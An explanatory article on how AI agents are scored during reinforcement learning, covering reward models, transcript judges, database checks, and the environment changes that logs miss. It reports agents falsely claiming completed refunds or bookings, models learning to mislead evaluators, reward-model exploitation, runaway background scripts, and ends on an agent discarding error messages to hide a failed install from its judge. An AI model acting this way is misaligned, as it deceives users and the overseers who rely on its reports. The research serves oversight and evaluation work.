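# Reward models that score transcripts and the effects of AI agents on the world

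## How an AI agent is scored during training

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools. It may look up a customer's record, edit a file, run a program or send a message, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good work, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers usually compute the reward from a written record of the attempt or with a program that inspects the result. Either way, the reward reflects only part of the agent's effect on the world, and how large a part depends on what the scorer receives.

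### The training loop

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The agent receives a written task. It produces some reasoning and an action, the environment (the computer system it works in) executes the action and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent stops or uses up its allowance of turns or text. A scorer then assigns the reward. The transcript is the text of the whole attempt, while the action log contains only the tool calls and their replies.

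A single reward says little, since a 1 could mean a good attempt or an easy task. So the agent attempts the same task several times, with varying results because a language model picks its words partly at random, and the algorithm compares the rewards within the group. In the widely used method that Pu and colleagues build on, group-relative policy optimization, each attempt gets an "advantage":

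advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words and tool calls in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

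Each attempt gets a single advantage, which applies to every action in it. In any one update, a pointless call in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the calls that solved the task. This effect averages out only over many attempts, and only if the pointless call does not affect the score. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Pu and colleagues worry about this for hard tasks. If an agent succeeds one time in twenty, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of thirty-two has an 81% chance. Training also cannot respond to any difference between attempts that does not affect the score.

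Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's model Beam made more than 100 million training attempts in four weeks. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour. That is too many transcripts for people to read, so the scoring has to be automated.

### Where the score comes from

The common sources are reward models, judges and success checks, and developers often combine them.

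A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another AI model, look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give each answer a number R, such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. In the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

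so that equal numbers mean a coin toss and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. R is a function of text. Two attempts that produce the same text get the same reward, whatever each of them did to a database.

Reflection AI uses a related method to train Beam for open-ended conversation. Its "generative" reward model is a language model that compares Beam's final answer with a fixed reference answer on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and returns one of five grades. The company collected new human ratings every two weeks, with five raters for each pair of answers, and periodically recalibrated the reward model against them.

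A judge is a person or a language model that reads an attempt and scores it, usually against written criteria (a rubric). In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) give their judge the agent's actions, the tools' replies, the user's replies and the final answer, but never the true state of the system afterwards. They study this kind of judge because inspecting the true state can be slow or expensive, and a real test in a live business may do harm, for example by issuing a refund just to grade the agent.

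Judges can examine quite different evidence of an agent's work, even within one company's training run. In Beam's software training, a judge looks for cheating in attempts that have passed their automated tests, and it receives only the final code change. For reports, spreadsheets and presentations, Reflection AI uses a judge with tools, which opens the files, checks the calculations against the source material and scores each criterion separately. Another judge looks for shortcuts in how the agent earned its credit.

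A success check is a program that inspects the result and returns pass or fail. It may run tests on code or compare a database with the expected one. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks use a "state hash", a short fingerprint of the environment's final state, which the program compares with the fingerprint of the correct state. Others use programmed rules or a rubric, and an attempt earns 1 only if it meets every criterion. A success check can use information that isn't in the transcript, but it covers only what its author thought to compare.

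### Two simulated environments

Much of the research on scoring agents uses two families of simulated tasks, one built around customer service and the other around everyday apps.

*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks created at the company Sierra. The agent works for a fictional online shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer from a script. The agent has a policy document and can read and write the company's database only through a set of tools. The customer cannot see the tool calls.

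When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the final database is identical to the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain certain required facts, such as an amount of money. The reward is the product of the two results, each 0 or 1, so the agent must pass both checks. An exact comparison works because the designers wrote each task to allow only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but still produces the expected database.

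*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers also have tools. A customer with no mobile data can switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through it. Tasks in *τ²-Bench* can combine several kinds of check, including the database comparison, tests of particular conditions and plain-language statements about the conversation. The telecom tasks use only tests of conditions, such as whether the phone now has service. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), adds banking and voice calls and corrects faults in the older tasks. Its banking tasks still measure success by updates to the database, not by how convincing the conversation sounds.

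AppWorld simulates personal apps for things like payments, email, shopping and music. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it has 750 tasks and nine apps, which an agent operates through 457 programming interfaces (commands by which one program controls another). The agent writes Python code. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a training attempt lasts up to 30 turns. At each turn, the system runs the agent's code and returns the output or the error message. Once the agent marks the task as complete, a set of tests examines the stored data, and the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. Pu and colleagues also train on AppWorld, but they give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, because they suspect that partial credit can reward progress in the wrong direction.

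AppWorld's tests also check for some changes that the task did not require. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner, and the tests check which database tables changed and whether any older request was edited or deleted. The tests do not catch every unrequired change. Abrich (2026) showed in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that a duplicate payment request passed.

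### One refund, several layers

An airline agent like those in tau-bench might get a message from a customer who says she is ill and asks it to cancel her trip and refund her. Her brother is on the same reservation. Under the fictional airline's policy, the agent can cancel only whole trips, and only after the customer explicitly agrees. Refunds go to the original payment method within 5 to 7 business days. The policy also limits who may cancel, for example by requiring travel insurance for most economy tickets. The cancellation tool does not enforce these conditions, so the agent has to check them.

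An agent may end by saying that the trip is cancelled and the refund is on its way, but this may be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. A scorer can also check the calls the agent made and what the database holds afterwards. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) illustrates tau2-bench's database check with an order whose status has changed to "refunded". That is better evidence than the agent's message, though it doesn't prove that the money reached the customer's card.

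The agent may also have made other changes, such as cancelling a second reservation of the customer's by mistake or issuing a travel voucher that nobody requested. Weeks later, the customer either has her money or is calling her bank about it. Her brother, who never spoke to the agent, has lost his seat.

| What happened | Reward model (input: final answer) | Judge (input: transcript) | Success check (input: database) |
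|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent said | Final answer only | Yes | Only if the check also searches the messages |
| Which calls it made | No | Yes | No, only their stored results |
| What the database holds on the booking and refund | No | Only as far as tool replies show it | Yes |
| What else changed | No | Only as far as tool replies show it | Yes if it compares everything; otherwise only the parts it inspects |
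| What happened to the customer weeks later | No | No | No |
| What happened to her brother | No | Only if someone mentions him | His cancelled seat, but not what losing it meant for him |

The gaps in the table have different causes. If the agent also cancels the wrong reservation and the tool returns only "done", the evidence is in the database but not in the transcript the judge reads. If the cancellation tool returns an error and the judge passes the attempt anyway because the closing message sounds confident, the evidence was in the transcript and the judge misread it. The refund's arrival can't be checked because it lies outside the simulation. The policy document in tau-bench's airline domain fixes the time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the episode ends with the conversation, before any bank could pay the refund. The brother exists only as a name in a record. Fuller logs would expose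 the wrong cancellation and a more careful judge would notice the error message, but neither would show whether the refund arrived.

### Why an omission matters

A reward that leaves out something people care about gives the agent no reason to protect it. This is often harmless. Abrich notes that a reward which ignores duplicate payment requests would neither teach an agent to send them nor teach it to stop. Problems arise when protecting what was left out lowers the score on something the reward does measure. Reflection AI, for example, subtracts a penalty for length, so the shorter of two equally correct attempts scores higher. An agent that stops to ask whether the brother still wants to fly would then score slightly lower than one that cancels without asking, provided both end with the same database. Training repeats such comparisons millions of times, so a small but consistent difference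 in reward can make cancelling without asking a habit.

Goodhart's law, as Quinn and colleagues state it, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track good work well enough before anyone optimises against it, but stop doing so once training favours whatever raises the score. Reflection AI ran into this with its conversational training. In the first version of the recipe, Beam's results on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as Beam learned to exploit its reward model.

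## Changes to the environment that transcripts and logs do not record

An entry in an action log has the name of the tool, the arguments the agent gave it, the text the tool returned and usually the time. The returned text is typically a success message, an error code or the records that the agent asked for. Nothing in the entry describes the environment state itself. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, write a tool call as a function:

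f(r, S) = (S′, O)

Here r is the request, S is the state before the call, S′ the state after it, and O the output. The log contains r and O. The change from S to S′ is what affects people, but a reader of the log has to infer it.

It is often easy to infer from the log what an agent changed. If a tool returns "order cancelled" and nothing else in the shop depends on the order, checking the database would reveal nothing more. The inference fails when the tool's reply omits part of the change or leaves it unclear whether anything changed, when the change happens on another system or after the log ends, and when the harm depends on facts outside the log.

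### What the reply leaves out

Business software often responds to one change by making others. A company might set a rule so that when an agent reassigns a laptop, the database also updates the new holder's security clearance, without a further call from the agent. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a copy of ServiceNow, a commercial system for managing IT requests and equipment. The copy had more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer automated workflows.

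In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose clearance is high enough for both. One workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items. Another takes away any item that needs a higher clearance than its holder has. The first assignment puts the employee over the limit, so their clearance drops and their existing equipment no longer complies. The agent receives only success messages. Even a routine action can cause many changes. A sample record from the system lists 88 changes in four tables after an update to a support ticket.

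Gupta and colleagues also gave four language models 50 action sequences in which hidden workflows led to a broken company rule, and asked them to name the rule and the action responsible. The models were right 4–6% of the time when they saw only the calls and replies, and 24–42% of the time when they also saw a list of every database change (table, field, old value, new value).

The models did better with the list because it contained evidence missing from the calls and replies. The remaining errors have another cause, since the models missed the violation even with the list, often in records of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments). These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably use the list better. Without the list, even a strong model has to guess what the company's hidden rules did.

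### Other systems and later times

A tool call can also change a computer whose records the scorer never receives. If an agent runs a command that opens a connection to an outside server, the log contains the command and its output, but not the traffic or its effects on the server. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that, during the training of Alibaba's model ROME, the developers learned of unauthorised network activity from a cloud firewall, and only then traced it to particular tool calls by matching timestamps.

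Other effects occur after the log ends. Coding agents routinely start programs that keep running, such as a server for previewing a website. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with tools to list these background programs, read the last 100 lines of their output and stop them. In that design, the output enters the log only when the agent requests it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents that left programs running in the background. They gave agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup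 Complete!" Both scripts were loops with no stopping condition. Another agent, Flux, set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

A careful reader of a log that ends at "Setup Complete!" could predict trouble from the commands that started the loops, but the log can't record the computing time the loops use afterward.

### Timeouts and repeated writes

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and gets no answer within the time limit. The request may never have arrived, it may still be in transit, or the charge may have gone through and the confirmation been lost. The log shows the same timeout in all three cases.

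Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle this when using simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software deployment. The experiments included 25,930 attempts in total. Li deliberately introduced faults and kept a ledger of every charge, post and message that took effect. The standard instructions told the agent to perform each action exactly once. The table gives the share of attempts in the main experiment that produced a duplicate.

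| What the agent sees | What happened | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The write took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | The write took effect anyway | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked whether the write, such as a charge, had gone through and repeated it only if they found nothing. This works if the charge has already been recorded. If the request is still in transit, the check finds nothing, the agent sends a second request and both take effect. The log then shows a timeout, a check, an empty result, a retry and a success, which looks like careful work. When a request is delivered twice, there is no error for the agent to react to, and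 stronger models did almost no better than weaker ones.

Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. To always finish the task within some time T when the original request will never take effect, an agent must resend the request by T. If the original will instead take effect after T, and perhaps appear in the service's listings later still, the agent sees the same thing until it resends. It therefore resends in this case too, and the customer pays twice. Waiting before the check helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When Li let delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy based on a one-hour maximum still produced duplicates in 16% of attempts.

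Oddly, the stronger models duplicated fewer writes on services where they could not check (13%) than on services where they could (28–31%). When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator.

The more reliable fix is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li offered keys on every write, agents used them in 98% of the attempts with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

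The agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicates. In 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The software that connects a model to its tools can also hide duplicates. In one test, this software repeated failed requests up to three times without reporting the retries to the model, so one call by the agent could become several requests to the service. With these retries, the share of attempts in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

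These rates describe what follows a fault, not how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. In attempts without a fault, agents produced essentially none.

### When harm depends on earlier facts

Some tool calls do what their log entries suggest and are still harmful. Deleting a folder is routine if there is a backup, but the same command may be disastrous without one.

Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, built 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but in one of them the action breaks company policy because of something earlier in the workflow. In one pair, an agent publishes a spring-sale update to a product page, with the required approval in the harmless version and without it in the risky one. In another pair, an agent sends an order notification, either to the customer's verified contact or to a different one. To create the risky versions,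 Cong and colleagues edited the earlier steps of a compliant workflow and left the last action unchanged. They kept a pair in this set only if no single step revealed the violation.

They then compared two automated judges. One received the final action, with all its arguments, and the company's policies, and it detected 9% of the violations. The other also received the user's request, the earlier steps and their outputs, and context records such as approvals and access rights. It reconstructed the relevant state from these before judging the action. It detected 96% of the violations and passed 94% of the harmless versions.

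That gap is much larger than the gap between a full log and the true state, because the weaker judge saw only the final action. Much of the evidence it lacked was in earlier log entries, and human annotators who read those entries without the separate context records mostly agreed with the stronger judge. But a rule-based safeguard that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the state left 92% of these violations in place, because it failed to use the evidence it had. The log lacks the evidence only when the decisive fact, such as an approval, is in a record that the agent never opened.

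Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty exists partly because they wrote the tasks to make the final action look benign. They also audited four weeks of work by a real company's marketing agent. Reconstructing the state raised detection by 49 percentage points in that audit, compared with 87 in the constructed tasks. The 49-point gain is still large, but an earlier audit of the same agent inspired the benchmark, so this audit isn't an independent test.

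### Comparing the system before and after

If a log omits a change to the environment, a scorer can save the environment's state before and after the agent acts and compare the two. Pysklo and colleagues do this for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

1. Create a fresh copy of the service with fixed starting data, and save its tables.
2. Let the agent work, then save the tables again.
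3. Match the records by their identifiers. A record that exists only in the later snapshot is an addition, one that exists only in the earlier snapshot is a deletion, and one that exists in both with different contents is a modification.
4. Account for every change. Each task comes with a list of required changes and of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the attempt scores zero.

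In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. If it also deletes another file, the comparison shows a deletion that wasn't part of the task, whatever the agent claims in its closing message.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a database comparison like tau-bench's to 507 business tasks. It lists the differences field by field, which exposes duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Some success checks are less strict. For example, the duplicate payment request in AppWorld passed.

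In a working company, colleagues and scheduled jobs change the same tables as the agent, so comparing two snapshots is not enough to tell who changed what. In an isolated copy of the environment, the agent is the only user, so the changes can be attributed to its actions, including changes made by rules that those actions triggered.

To find which call made a change, the scorer needs a snapshot after each call. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, compared states call by call for 128 simulated tools whose documentation did not describe their effects, and found that 79 only read data and 49 changed something. *Planarian* (2026), which presents a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, reports that taking a snapshot after every request added only 3% to the running time on 50 database tasks. Gupta and colleagues point out that tracking changes is harder in live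 business systems, where detailed change records can be slow and expensive and often require special access.

Snapshots taken only at the start and end also miss anything the agent did and then undid. An agent that deletes a file and recreates it can end in the same state as one that never touched it. Li's ledger avoids this by counting each effect as it happens. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the ledger still lists two charges.

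### Where the comparison stops

A comparison covers only the systems and fields that someone has chosen to save. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications, analytics and caches as irrelevant to the evaluation, so their copies of the services need not reproduce them. Gupta and colleagues left out ServiceNow's system tables, where a single action can cause hundreds of changes, to keep the record manageable. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calling, does not check which folder the agent is working in, so a move to the wrong folder goes unnoticed unless a later command reveals it. These are reasonable ways to keep a test practical, but some of the omitted changes matter to people, such as a notification to a colleague who may never look at the database record.

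A comparison of database tables would not show Ash's endless scripts either. The scorer would also have to save the list of running programs and scheduled jobs, and choose the right moment for the second snapshot. Li's simulator lets every request in transit finish before grading. A job like Flux's has no end date, so no snapshot is late enough to include all its effects.

In a simulated mail service, sending an email adds a record to a table, and the comparison detects it. A copy of a real email goes to the recipient's mail server, which the scorer cannot save or restore. *Planarian*'s system can reverse a database change with a compensating action, but no such action can undo the recipient's reading of a message. If the airline agent emails the customer's medical reason for cancelling to her brother, a comparison of the airline's systems can show that the message was sent, but not whether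 he read it or what he did next.

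## How human and AI judges read an agent's transcript

A judge can miss a failure even when the transcript clearly shows it. Quinn and colleagues give an example from tau-bench in which an airline agent tried to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up. The agent then told the customer that the flight was "successfully booked". An AI judge with a general-purpose rubric read the exchange, including the error, and confidently passed the attempt.

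A false success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the environment state shows that it is not. This is a worse problem for a scorer than a crash or a refusal, because nothing in the agent's last message suggests that anything went wrong.

### How common false success is

Advani examined 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's checks. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. It labeled a failure as false success if the message contained phrases such as "has been processed" or "you're all set", as honest failure if it contained phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "transferring you to a human", and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds of phrase or neither. In a hand check of 200 sorted failures, the human labels matched the program's 91.5% of the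 time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. They made up about 6% of all attempts when the telecom tasks are included. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these cases the reasoning consisted mostly of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

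In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can operate the phone and see whether it works, which may make a false claim hard to sustain. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because only one domain has this setup and it produced just 15 false successes.

AppWorld gives a cleaner measurement because some of its agents end by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had such an entry. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also excludes attempts that stopped without an entry and agent designs that never report failure.

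### What AI judges take as evidence

Advani then tested whether AI judges could detect false successes. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which together give each attempt a suspicion score. Advani measured accuracy with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen attempt from the comparison group, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to give higher suspicion scores to the comparison group than to the false successes.

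| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge read | The conversation, tool calls and tool replies | The names of the commands the agent called, in order |
| Comparison group | Real successes | Failures that the agent admitted |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simple classifier | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On tau2-bench, Advani tried five judge models with five kinds of instruction, such as a checklist or a request to review the transcript turn by turn. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving judges the benchmark's list of expected actions did not raise the best score, and Sonnet scored 0.63 with the list. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may do better.

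The judges seem to have relied heavily on how the agent described its work. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated honest failures 0.27 to 0.36 more likely to be failures than attempts that ended with confident language. So an agent that admitted it could not issue a refund tended to get a worse score than one that falsely claimed to have issued one.

The simple classifiers in the table count words and pairs of words, or commands and pairs of commands, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. If reviewers have time to check 10% of the tau2-bench attempts, the classifier's selection contains 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's, but half of the attempts the classifier selects are false alarms. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of one business, so its AUROC drops to about 0.7 or lower when it moves between airline and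 retail without new examples. It recognizes the usual patterns of false success in a familiar setting but cannot check whether a refund exists.

The AppWorld comparison is weaker evidence against judges than it appears from the scores. All 200 attempts in that test had failed, and the judge had to say whether the agent had completed the task. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The classifier was instead trained to identify which failed attempts had claimed success.

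The two tests also involve different problems. The AppWorld judges received no replies, so they were missing much of the evidence. On tau2-bench, the transcript included the tool replies, but the judges gave them too little weight. Those judges may also have been missing some evidence, because they may have read Advani's text version of each attempt, which cut tool replies to 300 characters.

### Separating missing evidence from misreading

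Mohammadi (2026) separated the two causes in *trajectory-judge* by using a simulated support desk. A script handled each refund request correctly, and Mohammadi inserted a single fault into a copy of the attempt, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply was identical to the original.

One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because the request and reply were identical in both. Its flags therefore did not distinguish faulty attempts from fault-free ones. A second judge used the same model but received every step, with instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 correct attempts.

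The step-checking judge saw every step but usually missed another type of fault, an invented promise in the agent's reply. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the attempt. Mohammadi used four such sentences. The judge caught one of them all eight times and the other three only once in 42 attempts. It compared the agent's steps with the written procedure but rarely compared the reply with the steps.

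The judge's instructions also affected how many errors it caught. In 50 cases, the agent looked up an order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge could see every step, but it caught 6 of these errors when told to assess only the reply and all 50 when told to check each step.

Inserted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. When a language model ran the support desk, 13 of 60 attempts broke a rule or ended in the wrong outcome, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. Mohammadi used small models, so the misreading rates may not apply to larger ones. The result for hidden faults applies to models of any size, because no judge can tell two attempts apart if it receives the same text for both.

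*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges that use screenshots to score phone-operating agents pass failed attempts when the last screen merely resembles the right one, or when the agent ignored a condition such as "cheapest". They also fail successful attempts when the change does not show on screen, as with an item deleted from a database, so an agent can lose a reward it earned.

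### Human judges

People make similar mistakes, and many reward models learn to predict human judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from a project with DeepMind, in which people trained simulated robots by choosing the better of two short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video, and the developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual guide.

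Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied single answers rather than agents. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models either to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, or to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to spot. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked quotations and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

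Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found in the code that the reward model never received the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received a copy cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limit on information was deliberate, since real evaluators often cannot read everything.

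The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it does not invalidate the measurements of the evaluators, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Those evaluators had the story and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, so their mistakes came from persuasive arguments and too little time.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent that displays its steps, summaries and screenshots. One participant, who had asked the agent to add items to a shopping cart, read in the log that it had added three and believed this, although the browser showed two. In a task comparing aquarium ticket prices, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result.

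Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped another twelve people find errors faster in a test but had no meaningful effect on their overall accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old interface. Participants in these studies often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

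*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that picks out the evidence behind a web agent's answer. When the agent was wrong, people submitted a correct answer in 68% of trials with the tool and 61% without it, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These studies are small, and their participants set out to check the agent. In interviews summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), however, seventeen developers described their usual oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

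### Rubrics tuned against true outcomes

Better criteria may make the judge more accurate. Quinn and colleagues start with a general rubric and a set of attempts whose true outcomes they know. The judge scores some of the attempts, and a language model reads the ones the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. After many rounds, they keep the rubric whose scores best match the true outcomes of a separate set of attempts. They call the result "reward-free" because the judge does not need the true outcome to score new attempts.

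The tuned rubric for tau-bench has five criteria, one of which requires the agent to fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation. Quinn and colleagues tested it on 62 new attempts, of which 52 had failed. The judge wrongly passed nine of the failures with the general rubric and six with the tuned one. With the tuned rubric, it correctly failed the "successfully booked" attempt. This is a third fewer errors, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many, and a difference of three attempts could easily be chance (p = 0.25). On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the number of failures wrongly passed fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

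The judge also rarely recognised success, passing only two of the ten successful tau-bench attempts with either rubric. Failing every attempt would have been more accurate (84%) than using the tuned rubric (77%). The same small model served as both agent and judge. A stronger judge might make better use of the criteria, but no rubric can provide evidence that is missing from the transcript.

### Judges that inspect the environment

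*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can look for evidence themselves. The benchmark has 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state. The judge can then open the files, query the database or operate the office program before giving a verdict. For search tasks, the judge can search the web.

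Shi and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of passes that are correct) and recall (the share of real successes that pass):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Access to tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks how a slide turned out. They were smallest for databases, at 2 and 6 points.

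Even so, the judges made many mistakes. If half the attempts are successes, a judge that passes everything gets an F1 score of 67. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the text alone, about the same as GPT-5 mini with tools, so careful reading can partly make up for not having access to the evidence. More rounds of inspection helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72, 76 and 74 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A judge with access to the evidence still has to decide what to check and interpret what it finds.

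The method also needs an environment that a program can restore. Shi and colleagues excluded office tasks whose final state varied between replays, and search tasks with quickly changing answers, such as shopping prices. An agent's work in a live business often has both problems.

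## What training on partial observations rewards

If a judge passes a failed attempt in an evaluation, one score is wrong. In training, the undeserved pass also makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it, and the agent makes many more attempts under the same judge. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically derived the consequences when people compare attempts they can only partly see.

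### The return that training learns

The model uses four quantities:

- s is everything that happens in the environment during an attempt, whether or not the judge sees it.
- G(s), the true return, is what the attempt would be worth to a judge who knew all of s.
- O(s), the observation, is the part that reaches the judge, such as a log file.
- B(s′ | o), the belief, is the probability that the judge gives to s′ having happened after observing o.

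The judge cannot know G(s), so Lang and colleagues assume that the judge values an attempt at its expected return, averaged over everything that might have happened:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The judge then chooses between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities described earlier, with G_obs in place of R. A reward model trained on enough of these choices recovers G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The standard method assumes that the judge saw everything, so it treats the result as G. Training therefore favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, rather than the highest average true return, J.

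B can be any belief, including an unreasonable one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe attempts by the features a judge cares about, such as whether a proof is correct, and allow the judge to be wrong about a feature even with the complete record. The same approach therefore covers both evidence the judge never received (a problem with O) and evidence the judge misread (a problem with B). It does not cover effects outside the environment, because G counts only what happens in s. *RLHS* (2025) makes the related objection that Lang and colleagues limit the user's interests to the interaction itself and leave out its later consequences.

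### Hiding failures and proving too much

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and a judge reads the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages, so that if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried it.

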